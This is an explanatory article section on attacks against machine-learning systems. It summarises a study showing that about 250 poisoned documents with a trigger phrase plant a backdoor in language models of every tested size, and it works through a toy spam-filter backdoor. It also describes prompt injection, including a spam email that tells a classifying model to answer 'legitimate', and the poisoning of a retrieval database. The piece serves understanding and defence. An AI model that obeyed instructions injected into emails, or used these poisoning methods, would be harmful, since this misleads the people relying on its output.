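For a classifier that accepts inputs from strangers, evasion is probably the more common problem. Phishers and identity fraudsters already manipulate the classifier's inputs, even if few use sophisticated methods. Poisoning deserves more concern when a system trains on data that outsiders can supply, as large language models do on an enormous scale.

### 250 poisoned documents

Developers train language models on text from the public web, and larger models usually train on more of it. Larger models would therefore be harder to poison if an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attackers need a fixed share by training models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with proportionally more text for the larger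 ones.

They planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random words or word fragments. They tried 100, 250 and 500 such documents and repeated each set-up three times, training 72 models in total.

The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Souly and colleagues measured the effect using perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They treated a rise of 50 as clear deterioration in the text, and the trigger caused a rise of more than 200.

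The toy spam filter shows one way in which this can happen. Its backdoor needed ten planted messages containing the invented words "zorbit" and "quenby". If the original training set grows and every word count grows with it, the same ten messages are still enough:

| Original training emails | Planted share | Score of "cheap pills zorbit quenby" |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.8% | −0.16 |
| 2,000 | 0.5% | −0.03 |
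| 20,000 | 0.05% | −0.01 |

The extra mail doesn't weaken the backdoor because none of it contains the invented words. Getting plain "cheap pills" through is harder, because more genuine spam means more evidence against those words. That attack takes 48 planted messages with 200 original emails and 478 with 2,000. The number of examples a poisoner needs can therefore stay constant for a backdoor but grow with the data for other attacks.

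This explanation is only partial, because a language model is far more complicated than a word count. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models also learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. They found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. They also found it in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks, where the number of poisoned examples remained the main factor even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

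An attacker could plausibly place 250 documents on the web, but that doesn't guarantee a working backdoor in a finished product. The developer's filters might discard the documents. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors planted this early survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Their backdoors also produced simple behaviour, and more complicated behaviour might need more examples. The result is still a good reason not to measure risk by the percentage of poisoned data.

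### Does the division fit language models?

Poisoning carries over to language models without much change, but evasion doesn't. For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues discuss poisoning, direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker gives the model its input. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in a source, such as a web page, document or database, that the model will read while working for somebody else.

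NIST's index of attacks on generative systems doesn't include evasion, and MITRE lists "Evade AI Model" only for predictive systems. OWASP explains that people usually call fooling a generative model with a crafted prompt "direct prompt injection", even though this also fools a model through its input.

Prompt injection and evasion are both exploratory attacks because they happen at test time and leave the model's parameters unchanged. Evasion disguises an input so that the model misclassifies it, while prompt injection gets the model to follow instructions in text it was only supposed to process, even though it may have interpreted that text correctly.

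The mathematics of evasion is also hard to apply to a chatbot. A request for a poem has no single correct label, so there is no decision boundary to cross, and someone who writes a malicious instruction from scratch has no original input to stay close to. NIST also associates prompt injection with a broader range of harms. It lists evasion only as an integrity violation, but lists prompt injection under integrity, availability, privacy and misuse (getting a model to do something its developers tried to prevent).

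Attacks on a language model come closest to ordinary evasion when the model works as a text classifier. Vassilev and colleagues mention sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative. Suppose a company replaces the toy filter with a language model and asks it to label each email "spam" or "legitimate". There are now two labels with a boundary between them, so a spammer who rewords an advertisement until the label changes is committing evasion in the usual sense. The spammer can search for the right wording with the label-only methods that work on other classifiers.

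The spammer might instead add a sentence telling the model to answer "legitimate". The old filter could only add up the weights of the words in that sentence, but a language model might follow the instruction. Either way, an altered input gets the wrong label, which meets the definition of evasion. With the language model, the attack is also indirect prompt injection, because the instruction comes from a stranger's email and not from the company that gave the model its task.

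The distinction affects how the company should fix the problem. Training the model on reworded advertisements may help it recognise more spam without teaching it to ignore instructions in emails. A model that never followed those instructions could still mistake a well-disguised advertisement for a legitimate message.

Language models can also make it harder to separate training data from test inputs. Suppose the company's model looks up similar past emails in a shared database before it answers. An attacker who gets one misleading email into the database could, like a poisoner, change how the model labels other people's mail, but without changing any parameters. The healthcare survey *SoK* treats planting material that a system later retrieves as a separate capability from control over training data and control over test inputs. A defender who checks only the training set and the incoming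 email would miss the planted email.
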